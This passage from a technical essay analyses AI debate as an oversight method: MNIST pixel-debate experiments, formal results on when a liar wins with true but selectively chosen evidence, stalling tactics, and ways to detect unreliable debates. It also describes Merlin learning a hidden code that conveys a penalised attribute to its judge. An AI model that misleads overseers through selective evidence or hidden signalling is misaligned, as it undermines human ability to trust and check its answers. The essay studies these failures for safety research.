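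Their judge knows how probable every world is and updates its belief correctly on the value of each revealed feature, but it ignores that a debater selected the feature. If a debater searches a hundred features and finds only one that helps its case, the judge gives that feature the same weight as if it had been picked at random.

The MNIST judge matches this description in that it treats the revealed pixels as if they were random. It is harder to say how correctly it updates, because Irving and colleagues did not estimate how well an ideal judge would do on the same pixels. Without that estimate, we can't tell how many of the judge's errors came from imperfect learning and how many from pixels that fit several digits.

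### How far the debaters can push the judge

Whatever answers the debaters give, one of them wants the judge's final belief to be as high as possible and the other wants it to be as low as possible. If both play perfectly, the result depends only on who goes first. Kovařík and Carey wrote the two possible results as

low end = max min … max min (final belief)

high end = min max … min max (final belief)

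At each "max", a debater picks the feature that leads to the highest final belief, and at each "min", the opponent picks the one that leads to the lowest. The debater who wants a high belief goes first in the top line and second in the bottom line. The top line can never exceed the bottom one, because going second is at least as good as going first.

Suppose there are four features, a, b, c and d, and each debater reveals one. The judge's final belief is 0.8 if they reveal a and b, or c and d, and 0.3 if they reveal any other pair. If the debater who wants a high belief goes first, the opponent can always reveal a feature that doesn't complete the pair, and the belief ends at 0.3. If that debater goes second, it can always complete the pair, and the belief ends at 0.8.

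Kovařík and Carey proved that the best answers are exactly those between the low and high ends of the range. An honest debater can therefore lose. If the true value of f in the example is 1, a debater who answers 1 will lose to one who answers 0.8, because both possible final beliefs, 0.3 and 0.8, are closer to 0.8. The scoring rewards a debater for predicting what the judge will believe, which matches telling the truth only if the judge ends up believing it. The largest error from good play is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range, which is 0.7 here.

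The pixel game with precommitment is easier for the honest player, who needs a final belief only slightly above one half because only two labels are in dispute. If f is 1 for the true digit and 0 for the named lie, the honest player wins in either order when the whole range is above one half, and the liar wins in either order when it is all below. If the range includes values on both sides of one half, as in the example with four features, whoever goes second wins. The strategy-stealing argument gives the same three groups of images.

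A large distance between the two ends is also a warning sign, because wherever the truth lies, at least one end must be wrong by half that distance or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggested that a debate is probably unreliable if reversing the order of play greatly changes the debaters' scores.

By this standard, the pixel games without precommitment look less reliable than those with it, because going second helped the honest player much more. The comparison is rough, because a win rate across thousands of images doesn't measure how far the judge's belief moves on any one of them. A small difference between the two orders doesn't prove that a debate is reliable either, since the judge could reach the same wrong belief in both.

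### How many reveals are enough

Kovařík and Carey found that if the answer depends on at most N features, a debate with N rounds is long enough to guarantee the truth. Either debater can use its N turns to reveal every feature that matters. The opponent can add other true facts but can't hide or change what the judge has already received. The judge then knows the exact value of f, so the low end and the high end both equal the truth.

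The guarantee holds regardless of how persuasive any individual feature is. The judge doesn't need to be suspicious of selected evidence, because nothing relevant remains hidden. The second debater matters only when the first would rather hide a decisive feature.

In the six-pixel game, the guarantee would apply only to images whose digit three pixels can settle. A shape is usually a 5 because of the path a stroke takes across dozens of pixels, and three points rarely determine that path. If the answer depends on even one more feature than a debater can reveal, the debate may fail completely in the worst case.

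A second result covers debates too short to reveal everything. Each reveal gives only one binary digit of a feature's value, which halves the range of possible values. The result also requires some features to matter much more than others. The first can account for up to half of the variation in the answer, the second for up to a quarter, the third for up to an eighth, and so on.

Under these conditions, a debater can concentrate on the most important features. If L is the most that the answer can vary between worlds, the proof limits the error after 1 + 2 + … + n rounds to

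L × (n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

This is about 31% of L after six rounds and 0.6% after 55. The paper's headline formula gives a smaller limit for short debates, but the proof doesn't support it. The result is encouraging for questions where a few facts matter far more than the rest. It doesn't explain the results of the pixel game, because no single pixel in an image of a digit accounts for half the answer.

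### When pieces of evidence add up

The pixel game is closer to a third case, in which each side has many pieces of evidence and time to present only the best few. Kovařík and Carey analysed a version where the pieces are independent once the true answer is fixed, so learning one piece doesn't change the probability of any other.

The calculation is simplest in log-odds. If the judge believes that the true label is right with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of this. A belief of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a belief of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then becomes addition. Each revealed feature changes the log-odds by

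log [P(feature | truth) / P(feature | lie)]

where each P is the probability of the feature's value if that answer is correct. The size of this change is the feature's evidence strength. In the earlier example, the upper-right pixel favoured the 5 by 10 to 1, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds of the 5. The bottom pixel favoured the 6 by 1.2 to 1, which subtracts about 0.2.

Every feature now supports the truth, supports the lie, or makes no difference. Each player's best plan is to reveal the strongest features on its own side, whatever the opponent does. With N reveals each, the result is

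final log-odds = prior log-odds + strongest N items for the truth − strongest N items for the lie

Suppose the judge starts at 50%. The honest player's three strongest items have strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and the liar's have strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. If the honest player goes first, the debate runs as follows:

| Reveal | Player | Change in log-odds | Total | Judge's belief in the truth |
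|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | honest | +2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 2 | liar | −1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3 | honest | +1.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 4 | liar | −0.7 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 5 | honest | +1.2 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 6 | liar | −0.4 | 2.6 | 93% |

If the liar goes first, the judge's belief in the truth initially falls to 27% but still ends at 93%. If the liar makes its three reveals and the honest player makes none, that belief ends at 11%. The honest player only has to reveal stronger evidence than the liar did, without showing that anything the liar revealed was wrong or irrelevant.

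After four reveals, the truth is ahead by 1.8 and the result of this debate is certain, because the players reveal their strongest items first and the liar's last item can't be stronger than 0.7. Kovařík and Carey pointed out that a judge could use this reasoning to stop a debate early. It also limits how far the judge's belief can be from the belief that all the evidence would justify, but for images of digits the limit is too loose to be useful. If 94 lit pixels remain hidden and each could have a strength of up to 1.2, together they could change the log-odds by almost 113, while the whole debate changed them by only 2.6.

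The judge's final belief is correct if the unused evidence on each side balances. If the honest player has unused items worth 3.0 and the liar has unused items worth 1.0, the full evidence would give log-odds of 4.6 instead of 2.6. The judge would be right about the label but less confident than it should be. The error becomes serious when the liar has a few strong items and the honest player has many weak ones.

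Pixels are not independent in the way this model requires. Two neighbouring lit pixels usually belong to the same stroke, so the second gives the judge little new information, and adding their strengths would count the stroke twice. One player's reveal can therefore change how much evidence another pixel provides, which would make the order of play matter.

The 2018 results allow a rough check of whether the evidence is independent, because if it is, the order of play makes no difference to the final belief. With precommitment, the honest player's win rate differed by only about 3 percentage points between the two orders, as expected if the strengths of pixels roughly add up. But the gap would also be small if one player usually won by so much that the order couldn't change the winner.

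The model assumes that the judge weighs each piece of evidence correctly, so it leaves out the possibility that an opponent helps mainly by limiting how far one player can exploit the judge's mistakes.

### What economists assume about the judge

Economists had studied a similar problem for decades before the pixel experiment. In their models of verifiable disclosure, an informed party may withhold information but can't lie about it. A seller, for example, can publish a genuine test result or say nothing.

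A classic result is that a suspicious audience can make even a single party reveal almost everything. *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) tested this with a game in which a sender receives a number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the number, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher. A sender with a 5 should reveal it. Silence then suggests that the number is at most 4, so a sender with a 4 should reveal it too, and the same reasoning continues down to 2. A receiver who understands this will treat silence as a sign of a 1.

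The MNIST judge can't reason this way, because it draws no conclusions from what a player leaves hidden.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition can make up for this kind of naivety. They found that a decision-maker who is well informed and understands the parties' motives may not need competition. If the decision-maker lacks this information or understanding, competition is not enough in general, but it can reduce or even remove the need for both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

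The pixel game fits the last case well, because the judge knows nothing about the players' motives but their interests are completely opposed. The result can't be applied directly, though, because Milgrom and Roberts asked whether competition brings out all the relevant information, and the pixel game ends with most of the image hidden.

Sheth's experiment provides some evidence that competition can help naive people. In one version, each receiver faced a single sender. In the other, two senders each had their own number, and the one the receiver preferred was more likely to be paid. Competition raised the share of senders who revealed a 2 from 24.6% to 41.3%, and the share who revealed a 3 from 71.4% to 85.0%. Receivers were no better at guessing the hidden numbers, but they earned more because senders hid fewer of them. The comparison with debate is loose, since the senders competed to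 be chosen rather than arguing over the same fact.

None of this deals with the limit on how much each side can reveal. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a model centred on that limit. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five aspects of the situation each support one outcome, and the correct outcome is the one that most of them support. Two debaters know all five aspects, but each can reveal only those that support its own side, and the listener has time for only two arguments in total. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that would lead the listener to the wrong outcome in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of aspects.

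| Procedure | Fewest possible mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

A debate in which the speakers take turns can therefore do better than a single speaker, but only if the listener follows an unusual rule. In the best debate that Glazer and Rubinstein found, if the first debater reveals aspect 1, the second can win only by revealing aspect 2, even though every aspect carries the same weight. The listener treats any other reply as an admission that aspect 2 supports the first debater.

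People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and they could reply with evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the closest of the four to Bangkok, although distance had no bearing on the question. The MNIST judge couldn't apply such a rule because it receives only the final mask.

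A listener who takes each argument at face value does much worse in this model. If one debater can win by presenting any two favourable aspects, the listener makes 10 mistakes. If each debater reveals one aspect, the two arguments cancel out whenever both sides have something to reveal, so the listener has to guess in 30 of the 32 combinations and will be wrong in about 15. For this listener, replacing the speaker's second argument with an opponent's reply makes the decision less accurate.

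All the evidence in that debate is true, and the correct side always has more of it, but this doesn't help because each side can reveal only one aspect and all the aspects are equally strong. The MNIST judge also takes evidence at face value and receives the same number of pixels from each player, so the honest player gains an advantage only if its few pixels are stronger evidence than the liar's.

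## When can a liar win by showing only true pixels?

The liar won on 11.1% of images in six-pixel games with precommitment. Irving and colleagues counted how often each true digit lost to each false one, and found that most of the liar's successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. When the same judge saw six random pixels, it made many kinds of mistakes, with no obvious pattern.

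We should expect some clustering among successful lies when both players search for good pixels. Randomly drawn pixels might make a 5 look like a 3 one time and a 6 the next, so the errors spread across digits. In a debate, the liar faces an opponent who is looking for the best reply, so only the strongest lies succeed. This explains why successful lies cluster, but not why they cluster on 8 and 9.

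### The missing blank spots

The researchers explained that a liar could win because players could reveal only lit pixels. An honest player defending a 5 therefore couldn't reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, which would have refuted the claim that the digit was an 8.

A digital clock shows why this would help 8 and 9 in particular. Each digit lights some of seven segments, and an 8 lights all of them. Every segment lit in a 5 is therefore also lit in an 8, so only an unlit segment can prove that the digit is not an 8. The 9 contains all the lit segments of five other digits (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7), while no digit besides 8 and 9 contains more than two others. Handwriting is less regular, but a handwritten 8 still covers most of the strokes of a 5, and a 9 is close to a 4 with its top closed.

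The rules can deprive the honest player of strong evidence. Suppose that a pixel on the right side of the upper loop is lit in 70% of 8s and 10% of 5s. If the image is a 5 and this pixel is black, revealing it would favour the 5 by 90% to 30%, or 3 to 1. Three independent black pixels like this would favour the 5 by 27 to 1. The rules don't let the honest player reveal any of them, and leaving them hidden gives the judge no information.

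In the paper, Irving and colleagues called the pattern "likely" a result of the restriction, but in the post they said only that it may be one. They did not run the game with black pixels allowed. Allowing them would also give the liar new moves, such as revealing a small break in a carelessly written 8 and claiming the digit is a 3. The judge would need retraining on pixels drawn from the whole image. If 100 of the 784 pixels are lit, six random pixels would include fewer than one lit pixel on average, so the judge would probably be much less accurate on random pixels. A fair test would compare how often each lie succeeds under the two rules, as well as the overall win rates.

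### When chosen evidence is worse than random evidence

A liar can also win when the honest player has plenty of evidence to reveal. In the model where the strengths of independent pixels add up, only each side's strongest few pixels count, so a side with a few strong pixels has an advantage over a side with many weak ones.

Suppose an image has 23 lit pixels. Twenty of them each add 0.3 to the log-odds of the truth, and the other three each subtract 1.0. The judge starts at 50%, so seeing every pixel would bring the log-odds to 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0, or a belief in the truth of about 95%. In a debate with three reveals each, the honest player can add only 0.9 while the liar subtracts 3.0. The final log-odds are −2.1, and the judge's belief in the truth is about 11%.

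Six random pixels would do much better. They would favour the truth by about 0.8 on average, and the result depends on how many of the liar's three pixels the draw includes:

| Liar's pixels among the six | Probability | Log-odds of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | +1.8 |
| 1 | 46% | +0.5 |
| 2 | 14% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1% | −2.1 |

The judge would therefore be right in about 84% of random draws, but never after a well-played debate. Good play always leads to the worst row in the table, because the liar can find all three of its pixels and the honest player has nothing comparable.

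A longer debate would fix this. After three turns, the liar has run out of pixels that support the lie and must reveal ones that support the truth. With seven turns each, the players would reveal eleven pixels for the truth and three for the lie, and the truth would be ahead by 0.3.

These numbers are invented, but a 5 that the liar calls an 8 could produce a similar pattern. The judge learned from randomly chosen lit pixels, and an 8 usually has more of them than a 5, so each one is less likely to be chosen. Suppose the 5 has 100 lit pixels, and an 8 has the same 100 plus 35 more. Each shared pixel is then 1.35 times as likely to be chosen from the 5 as from the 8, which gives it a strength of about 0.3 in favour of the 5. But a few pixels of an untidy 5 might lie where ink is much more common in 8s, and these would give the liar its strong evidence.

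On real images, a judge has been less accurate with chosen evidence than with random evidence, though in a test with one agent rather than two. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a judge trained on random masks was right on 55.6% of altered clothing images when given a random mask, and on 50.6% when the agent chose the evidence.

Irving and colleagues recognised that a debate following one line of argument may handle many small pieces of evidence badly. Their remedy was for one player to summarise all the evidence and for the other to challenge any part of the summary. Players in the pixel game can't make such claims, but if they could, the honest player in the example could claim that the 23 pixels add up to 3.0 and give a subtotal for each half of the image. If the liar disputed one half, the honest player would split it again, as in the debate about prime numbers,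 and after at most five splits they would disagree about a single pixel. Irving and colleagues expected this to work perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but they weren't sure that it would work in general.

### One feature too many

So far the pieces of evidence have been independent. A debate can fail more severely when the meaning of one feature depends on others. Kovařík and Carey proved that N reveals per debater are always enough if the answer depends on at most N features, but that the error can be 1, the largest possible, if the answer depends on N + 1.

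Their example is a conjunction, a statement that is true only if every one of its conditions holds:

φ = W₁ ∧ W₂ ∧ … ∧ W_K

Each W is a feature, and φ is 1 only if all K features equal 1. When they all do, the honest debater has to reveal all K to prove that φ is 1. The opponent, who claims that φ is 0, can just reveal irrelevant features.

Suppose there are four features, each debater has three reveals, and the judge considers each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's belief that φ is 1 starts at about 6% and rises to 13%, 25% and finally 50% as the honest debater reveals three features. If the judge instead gives each feature a 1% chance of being 1, the final belief is only 1%, even though φ is 1 and the judge has seen that three of the four features are 1. As the chance the judge gives each feature of being 1 approaches zero, the error approaches its maximum.

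The same thing can happen when the answer can be any number in a range. Suppose each feature is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and f is the product of the 99th powers of all the features. If every feature equals 1, so does f. But if even one feature is hidden, the judge's estimate drops to 0.01, the average value of that feature's 99th power.

These failures are rare if the judge's expectations are accurate. With four features that are each 1 half the time, all four equal 1 in only one world out of 16. In the other 15, the debater who claims that φ is 0 can prove it by revealing a single 0. The average error is therefore about 3%. Kovařík and Carey warned that such failures could become normal with a biased judge. If each feature were 1 in 99% of worlds but the judge assumed 1%, the statement would be true about 96% of the time and the judge would nearly always reject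 it.

### Answers that every feature can reverse

For a question that fails in every world, Kovařík and Carey used exclusive-or:

ψ = xor(W₁, W₂, …, W_K)

Here ψ is 1 if an odd number of the features equal 1, and 0 if an even number do. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, so if the judge considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature, a single hidden feature keeps its belief at 50%, however many others it has seen. With N + 1 features, neither debater can reveal them all alone, and either can reveal irrelevant features to stop the other from finishing. The only best answer for both debaters is one half, so the error is one half in every world.

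If a judge answers one half, the user at least knows that the debate didn't settle the question. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance acceptable but wrote that successful lies "could be disastrous". The pixel judge can't express ignorance, because the rules require it to pick the digit with the higher logit even when the difference is tiny.

A small change makes the judge confident and unstable. Suppose there are nine features, all equal to 1, but the judge expects each to be 1 only 1% of the time. After each reveal, it assumes that the remaining features are probably all 0. If the debaters reveal six of the nine, its belief that ψ is 1 changes as follows:

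| Features revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief | 8% | 93% | 7% | 94% | 5% | 96% | 3% |

The true answer is 1, but the judge ends up almost certain that it is 0, and the judge's confidence grows with each reversal. Whoever moves last can choose the outcome, because revealing another relevant feature reverses the judge's belief, while revealing an irrelevant one leaves it almost unchanged.

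### Evidence that takes time to explain away

A liar can also use true but misleading facts to make the honest player run out of turns. To model this, Kovařík and Carey took an ordinary question f and multiplied it by a stalling function S:

f′ = f × S(x, y), where S(x, y) = 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and S(x, y) = 1 otherwise

The features x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1. An x of exactly 1 represents an unlikely problem, and a y of exactly 1 represents an equally unlikely fix. At first, S makes no difference to the judge's belief, because the problem is so improbable. If both the problem and the fix are present, the liar can reveal that x = 1, and the judge's belief in f′ drops to zero. The honest player then has to use a turn to reveal that y = 1.

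In the vacation debate, Bob's reply about expedited passports was this kind of fix. It removed Alice's objection but added no new reason to go to Bali.

Suppose each player has three reveals, and the honest player needs two of them to establish f. That leaves one reveal to answer a distraction. If the question includes two such problems and their fixes, the honest player needs four reveals and loses. Kovařík and Carey also described a stronger version, where the honest player must reveal k separate features to explain away one problem. With k = 2, the liar can defeat the honest player in this example with a single reveal.

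### What the order of play can detect

Kovařík and Carey's check for unreliable debates was to reverse the order of play and see how much the scores change. Under optimal play, the debater who argues second gains an expected score equal to the distance between the two answers. If the best answers cover a wide range, a debater's score may depend heavily on who goes second.

The check works well for the exclusive-or question with a judge who expects zeros, where the last player can push the final belief close to 0 or 1. The check can also reveal a distraction problem when a liar who moves last raises an objection that the honest player has no turn left to answer, and the honest player couldn't have answered every possible objection in advance.

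But the check misses the conjunction, whose proof gives the judge the same false belief in both orders, with an error of 1 and an order gap of zero. The gap is also zero for the exclusive-or question when the judge stays at 50%. It is zero for the 23-pixel example too, because the strengths of independent pixels add up to the same total in any order.

The 2018 results can be used to estimate how many of the liar's wins this check would find. If the players were perfect, reversing the order in six-pixel games with precommitment would change the winner on about a quarter of the images that the liar can win in at least one order. The liar would win the rest in both orders, so the check would miss them. Without precommitment, the check would find about 43% of the images that the liar can win. Precommitment greatly reduced the number of successful lies, but a larger share of those that remained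 would pass the check. This fits the explanation based on missing black pixels, because an honest player who can't reveal the decisive evidence will lack it in either order. These estimates are rough because the actual players were not perfect.

Irving and colleagues also proposed checking a debate by asking the judge for its opinion after each statement. If the opinion still swings from side to side at the end, the debate isn't working. This check would catch the judge that alternates between 93% and 7%, but miss the liar in the 23-pixel example. If the honest player goes first there, the judge's belief in the truth is 57%, 33%, 40%, 20%, 25% and finally 11%. The judge sides with the liar from the second pixel onwards, so the debate looks settled.

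### Which failures to expect with digits

The exclusive-or problem mostly doesn't arise with images of digits. If the digit depended on the pixels as an exclusive-or depends on its inputs, a judge who saw only part of the image would do no better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time with ten digits. The actual judge was right several times as often with four or six random pixels, so a small part of an image is often informative. Changing one pixel also rarely changes which digit a person would see.

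Distracting evidence is probably a milder problem for digits than for arguments in words. A lit pixel in the lower left could belong to the loop of an 8 or to the end of a 5's curve, so its meaning depends on the pixels around it. But the honest player doesn't have to explain that pixel away if it can reveal stronger evidence for the 5. The problem is worse in short games, where the honest player uses up most of its turns if it needs two pixels to outweigh one of the liar's.

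The 23-pixel problem seems more likely, especially when the false digit covers most of the true one's strokes. The honest player then has many pixels that fit both digits and only slightly favour the true one. One could check this by measuring how much each pixel changes the difference between the judge's logits for the two digits, although the result would depend on which other pixels were visible.

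Conjunctions matter for digits because a closed loop needs ink all the way around. Proving that a 9 is not a 4 requires showing the whole loop, which three pixels can't do. But the judge doesn't need proof, and one lit pixel where most 4s are open may be enough for it to pick 9. The reverse case, a 4 that the liar calls a 9, should be even easier for the honest player, because a single gap refutes the claim that the loop is closed. But the 2018 rules allowed players to reveal only lit pixels, so the honest player couldn't show the gap.

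## Did later replications get the same result?

In 2019, a team at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme for small-group research projects, repeated the pixel debate and found that the honest player won about as often as in the original. Vojtěch Kovařík, who co-developed the feature debate model, worked on it with Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal. Irving advised them, so the replication wasn't entirely independent, but the team wrote its own version of the game and used a different form of MCTS. Other researchers have since built related games with different rules, so their results measure somewhat different things.

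### The 2019 replication

The 2018 players had 10,000 rollouts per move. The 2019 team ran debates with 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts per move, which varied the players' strength while the judge stayed the same. They also added a ten-pixel game to the four-pixel and six-pixel ones. The honest player won more often in longer games, as it had in 2018.

Their players used the standard MCTS rule instead of PUCT. The standard rule's bonus for rarely tried moves shrinks more slowly with each trial, so the search tends to spread its rollouts more widely. With many rollouts this probably makes little difference.

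Strong players need a lot of computing time, so the team tested them on far fewer images:

| Rollouts per move | Test images | Standard error of a win rate near 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.1 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.1 points |

The setting with 10,000 rollouts matches the 2018 experiment. If the true win rate there is 88.9%, a test on 100 images will usually give between about 83% and 95%. The replication is therefore good evidence that the original result didn't come from a mistake in the code or a lucky judge. It can't confirm the smaller differences in the 2018 table, such as the 3 points the honest player gained by moving second under precommitment.

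The honest player's win rates fell between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, and the team suggested that the small samples might be the reason. The comparison is worth repeating on more images, because a real fall would mean that very strong search starts to favour the liar.

### What stronger players changed

A player with no rollouts reveals pixels at random, so games with precommitment between two such players provide the baseline missing from the 2018 paper.

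In the six-pixel games without precommitment, the honest player won about as often with 100 rollouts as with none, and clearly more often when both players searched harder. This supports the reading of the 2018 results in which good play helps the honest player more than the liar, but the advantage appears only once the players are fairly good.

The advantage of moving second followed a different pattern. It was large for players with a weak search, and most of it disappeared as the search got stronger. Two random players can't have such an advantage, because the judge ignores the order of the pixels. The team conjectured that moving last is easier for MCTS because it has to look fewer moves ahead, and that being able to react to the opponent isn't decisive in this game.

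The numbers for an image with 100 lit pixels make this plausible. In a six-pixel game, 100 rollouts are enough for the player choosing the sixth pixel to try all 95 remaining pixels on the judge, but they cover only about 1% of the 9,120 continuations that the player choosing the fifth pixel has to consider.

The 2018 results only partly fit this, because moving second still gave an advantage of 14 to 17 points in the games without precommitment. The gap may keep shrinking beyond 10,000 rollouts, or the 2019 samples may have been too small to detect the remaining gap. The difference between two win rates near 75%, each measured on 100 separate images, has a standard error of about 6 points.

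If weak search does cause most of the gap, that complicates the proposal to detect unreliable debates by reversing the order of play, because a large gap could just mean that the first player didn't search far enough.

### Clothing instead of digits

The team also ran the game on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. The honest player won somewhat less often than with digits in every version. The team thought this was mostly because clothes have more lit pixels, which raises the branching factor, the number of moves available at each turn.

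They put the increase at roughly a factor of ten, which seems too high. An image has only 784 pixels, so a garment can't have eight times as many lit pixels as a digit with 100. A smaller increase would still matter, because it applies at every turn. With 300 lit pixels instead of 100, there are about 800 times as many possible sequences of six reveals.

However, a larger tree makes the search harder for both players, so it would lower the honest win rate only if the honest player depends more on good search than the liar does, as the results for digits suggest. The clothes may also be harder to tell apart. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a classifier that saw whole images was right on 99.24% of digits but only 90.51% of clothes. If a shirt looks more like a coat than a shirt even in full view, an honest player may have no winning pixels to find. One could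 test the two explanations by checking whether the extra losses fall on images that a classifier also gets wrong when it sees them whole.

### Training a classifier from debates

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train agents, but their experiment trained only the judge. The 2019 team built a small working version of the training step. They used debates to teach a second network to recognise digits from whole images, without giving it the true labels:

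1. The network looks at an image and predicts a label.
2. Two MCTS players debate that label before a six-pixel judge. One defends it, and the other wins if the judge's top digit is anything else.
3. If the defender wins, the training program adjusts the network towards the label. If the defender loses, the network stays as it was.

Training was stable, and the network's accuracy became considerably higher than the honest player's win rate in the same debates. The team's explanation was that some of the errors probably cancel out.

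For example, suppose that for a typical 5 the judge accepts the claim "5" in 60% of debates, "8" in 10%, and every other label less often. A network that starts by guessing all ten labels equally often will get six adjustments towards 5 for every one towards 8. It can learn to answer 5 nearly every time, even though the true claim loses 40% of its debates, because the network isn't adjusted after a loss.

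This works only if the true label wins more often than any false one. If the judge accepts "8" more often than "5" for a particular style of 5, the network will learn to label it an 8. Such errors may be more common with strong players, since the successful lies in 2018 were mostly claims of 8 or 9.

The team could run only players with 100 rollouts, which they said give about the same results as random players. Training the network on the judge's opinions of randomly chosen pixels would therefore have worked about as well. They expected stronger players to produce a much more accurate network but did not test this. The true labels also influenced the network indirectly, because the judge had learned from them. The network did learn to classify whole images well from the rulings of a judge that saw only six pixels.

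### Would the players choose the truth?

The 2019 team also looked for a way to measure how often agents would choose the true answer if they could pick their own. They considered using the chance that the truth beats a randomly chosen false answer. They rejected this measure because the truth might win 99.9% of such debates while one particular lie wins even more often, which would give agents a reason to choose that lie.

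Their preferred measure, the truth-promotion likelihood, treats the choice of answer as a game. For digits, each agent picks a label, and its score is the expected result of a debate between the two labels, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can improve its score by changing only its own strategy, which may be a fixed label or a random mix of labels. The truth-promotion likelihood is the probability that an equilibrium strategy picks the true label, averaged over the equilibria if there are several.

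Suppose that a 5 beats every label except 8 in a debate, and that the 6 and the 8 both beat the seven remaining false labels. The outcome then depends on the results between 5 and 8 and between 6 and 8:

| 5 against 8 | 6 against 8 | Honest win rate | Truth-promotion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wins | 8 wins | 0% | 0 |
| 8 wins | 6 wins | 0% | 1/3 |
| whoever moves second wins | 8 wins | 50% | 1/2 |
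| whoever moves second wins | 6 wins | 50% | 3/4 |

The honest win rate here is the average over both orders of play. In the second row, 5 beats 6, 6 beats 8, and 8 beats 5, so the best strategy is to pick each a third of the time. In the last row, claiming 8 is riskier than claiming 5 because an opponent could answer with 6, so the equilibria favor the truth. The honest win rate is the same in both rows of each pair because it doesn't depend on how lies do against each other.

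Measuring this takes 45 pairs of labels per image, while the honest win rate needs only the nine pairs that include the true label. The team reported win rates, partly so readers could compare them with the 2018 results, and left this measurement for later.

A smaller game in *my personal research agenda version 1* lets an agent choose its own label. The game divides each MNIST image into 36 square cells, and the judge sees four of them. Agent A names a label and reveals cells to raise the judge's probability for it, while agent B, which doesn't have to defend a label, reveals cells to lower that probability. The program works backwards from the possible endings to find how well each label would do if both agents played their best, and A names the one that would do best. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, far fewer than the number of possible six-pixel masks for a typical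 digit.

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| A classifier sees the whole image | 99.08% |
| An agent reveals the best four cells for that classifier's answer | 99.07% |
| Debate, four turns of one cell each | 94.98% |
| Debate, two turns of two cells each | 94.84% |
| Consultancy | 89.80% |
| The judge sees four random cells | 59.33% |

The debate figures measure how often A's label was correct, so they don't show an improvement on the honest win rate of 88.9%. A can name the right label even when the judge would favor a different one, as long as every other label would do worse. The accuracy on random cells is almost the same as the 2018 judge's accuracy on six random pixels, but this is a coincidence, since four blocks of an image are quite different evidence from six pixels.

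The new rules partly restore the blank spots that the 2018 game left out. A cell that contains both ink and background can show where a stroke ends. A completely blank cell still gives the judge no information, because the program colours hidden cells black and the judge can't tell them from blank ones. A player can therefore pass a turn by revealing a blank cell. The design is very close to that of *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, so the two experiments aren't independent confirmations of each other.

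### Honest and dishonest selectors

*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) uses a similar game to explain an image classifier's decisions. Players argue for and against a decision using features from inside the classifier, which the method first sorts into a limited set of types. The tests used MNIST, simple geometric shapes and photographs of animal faces, and measured how well the debates reflected the classifier's reasoning. This aim differs from that of the original game, since a debate can faithfully explain a classifier's decision even when the classifier has got the digit wrong.

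*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies a game much closer to the pixel debate. Merlin reveals part of an image to help a judge, called Arthur, name the right class, and Morgana reveals part of it to make Arthur name a wrong one. Unlike the judge in the 2018 game, Arthur sees only one player's pixels at a time, without knowing which player chose them, and may answer "Don't know". Arthur also trains on the pixels that the players choose.

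Training the judge in this way could again produce a private code, like the one used by the teacher that shows a giraffe to mean "dog". Suppose pictures of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea whenever the picture has a boat and the sky whenever it has an island. Arthur would learn the code and always be right, although a patch of sea is no evidence of a boat. Morgana can exploit the code by showing the sky in a picture of a boat, so that Arthur mistakes it for an island. Arthur then has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to show something found only in boats.

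Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records. They trained Arthur to accept only men for a job, while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Merlin could reveal one item from each record. When the training ignored Morgana, Merlin revealed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer the person's sex from which item Merlin chose. When the training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to revealing the person's sex openly. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, about chance.

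They also proved a guarantee about Merlin's evidence. Its precision is the average chance that an image containing the revealed pixels belongs to the same class as the image they came from. With two equally common classes,

precision ≥ 1 − m − k × f / (1 − m + k × f)

where m is the share of images on which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's mask, and f is the share on which Morgana fools Arthur, each taken for the class where it is higher. The factor k is larger when Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding the same features. It also grows when a set of features is spread across many images of one class but packed into a few images of the other, because Morgana then has few chances to exploit a code based on them. If m and f are both 5% and k is 1, the precision is at least 90%. If k is 6, the guarantee drops to 71%.

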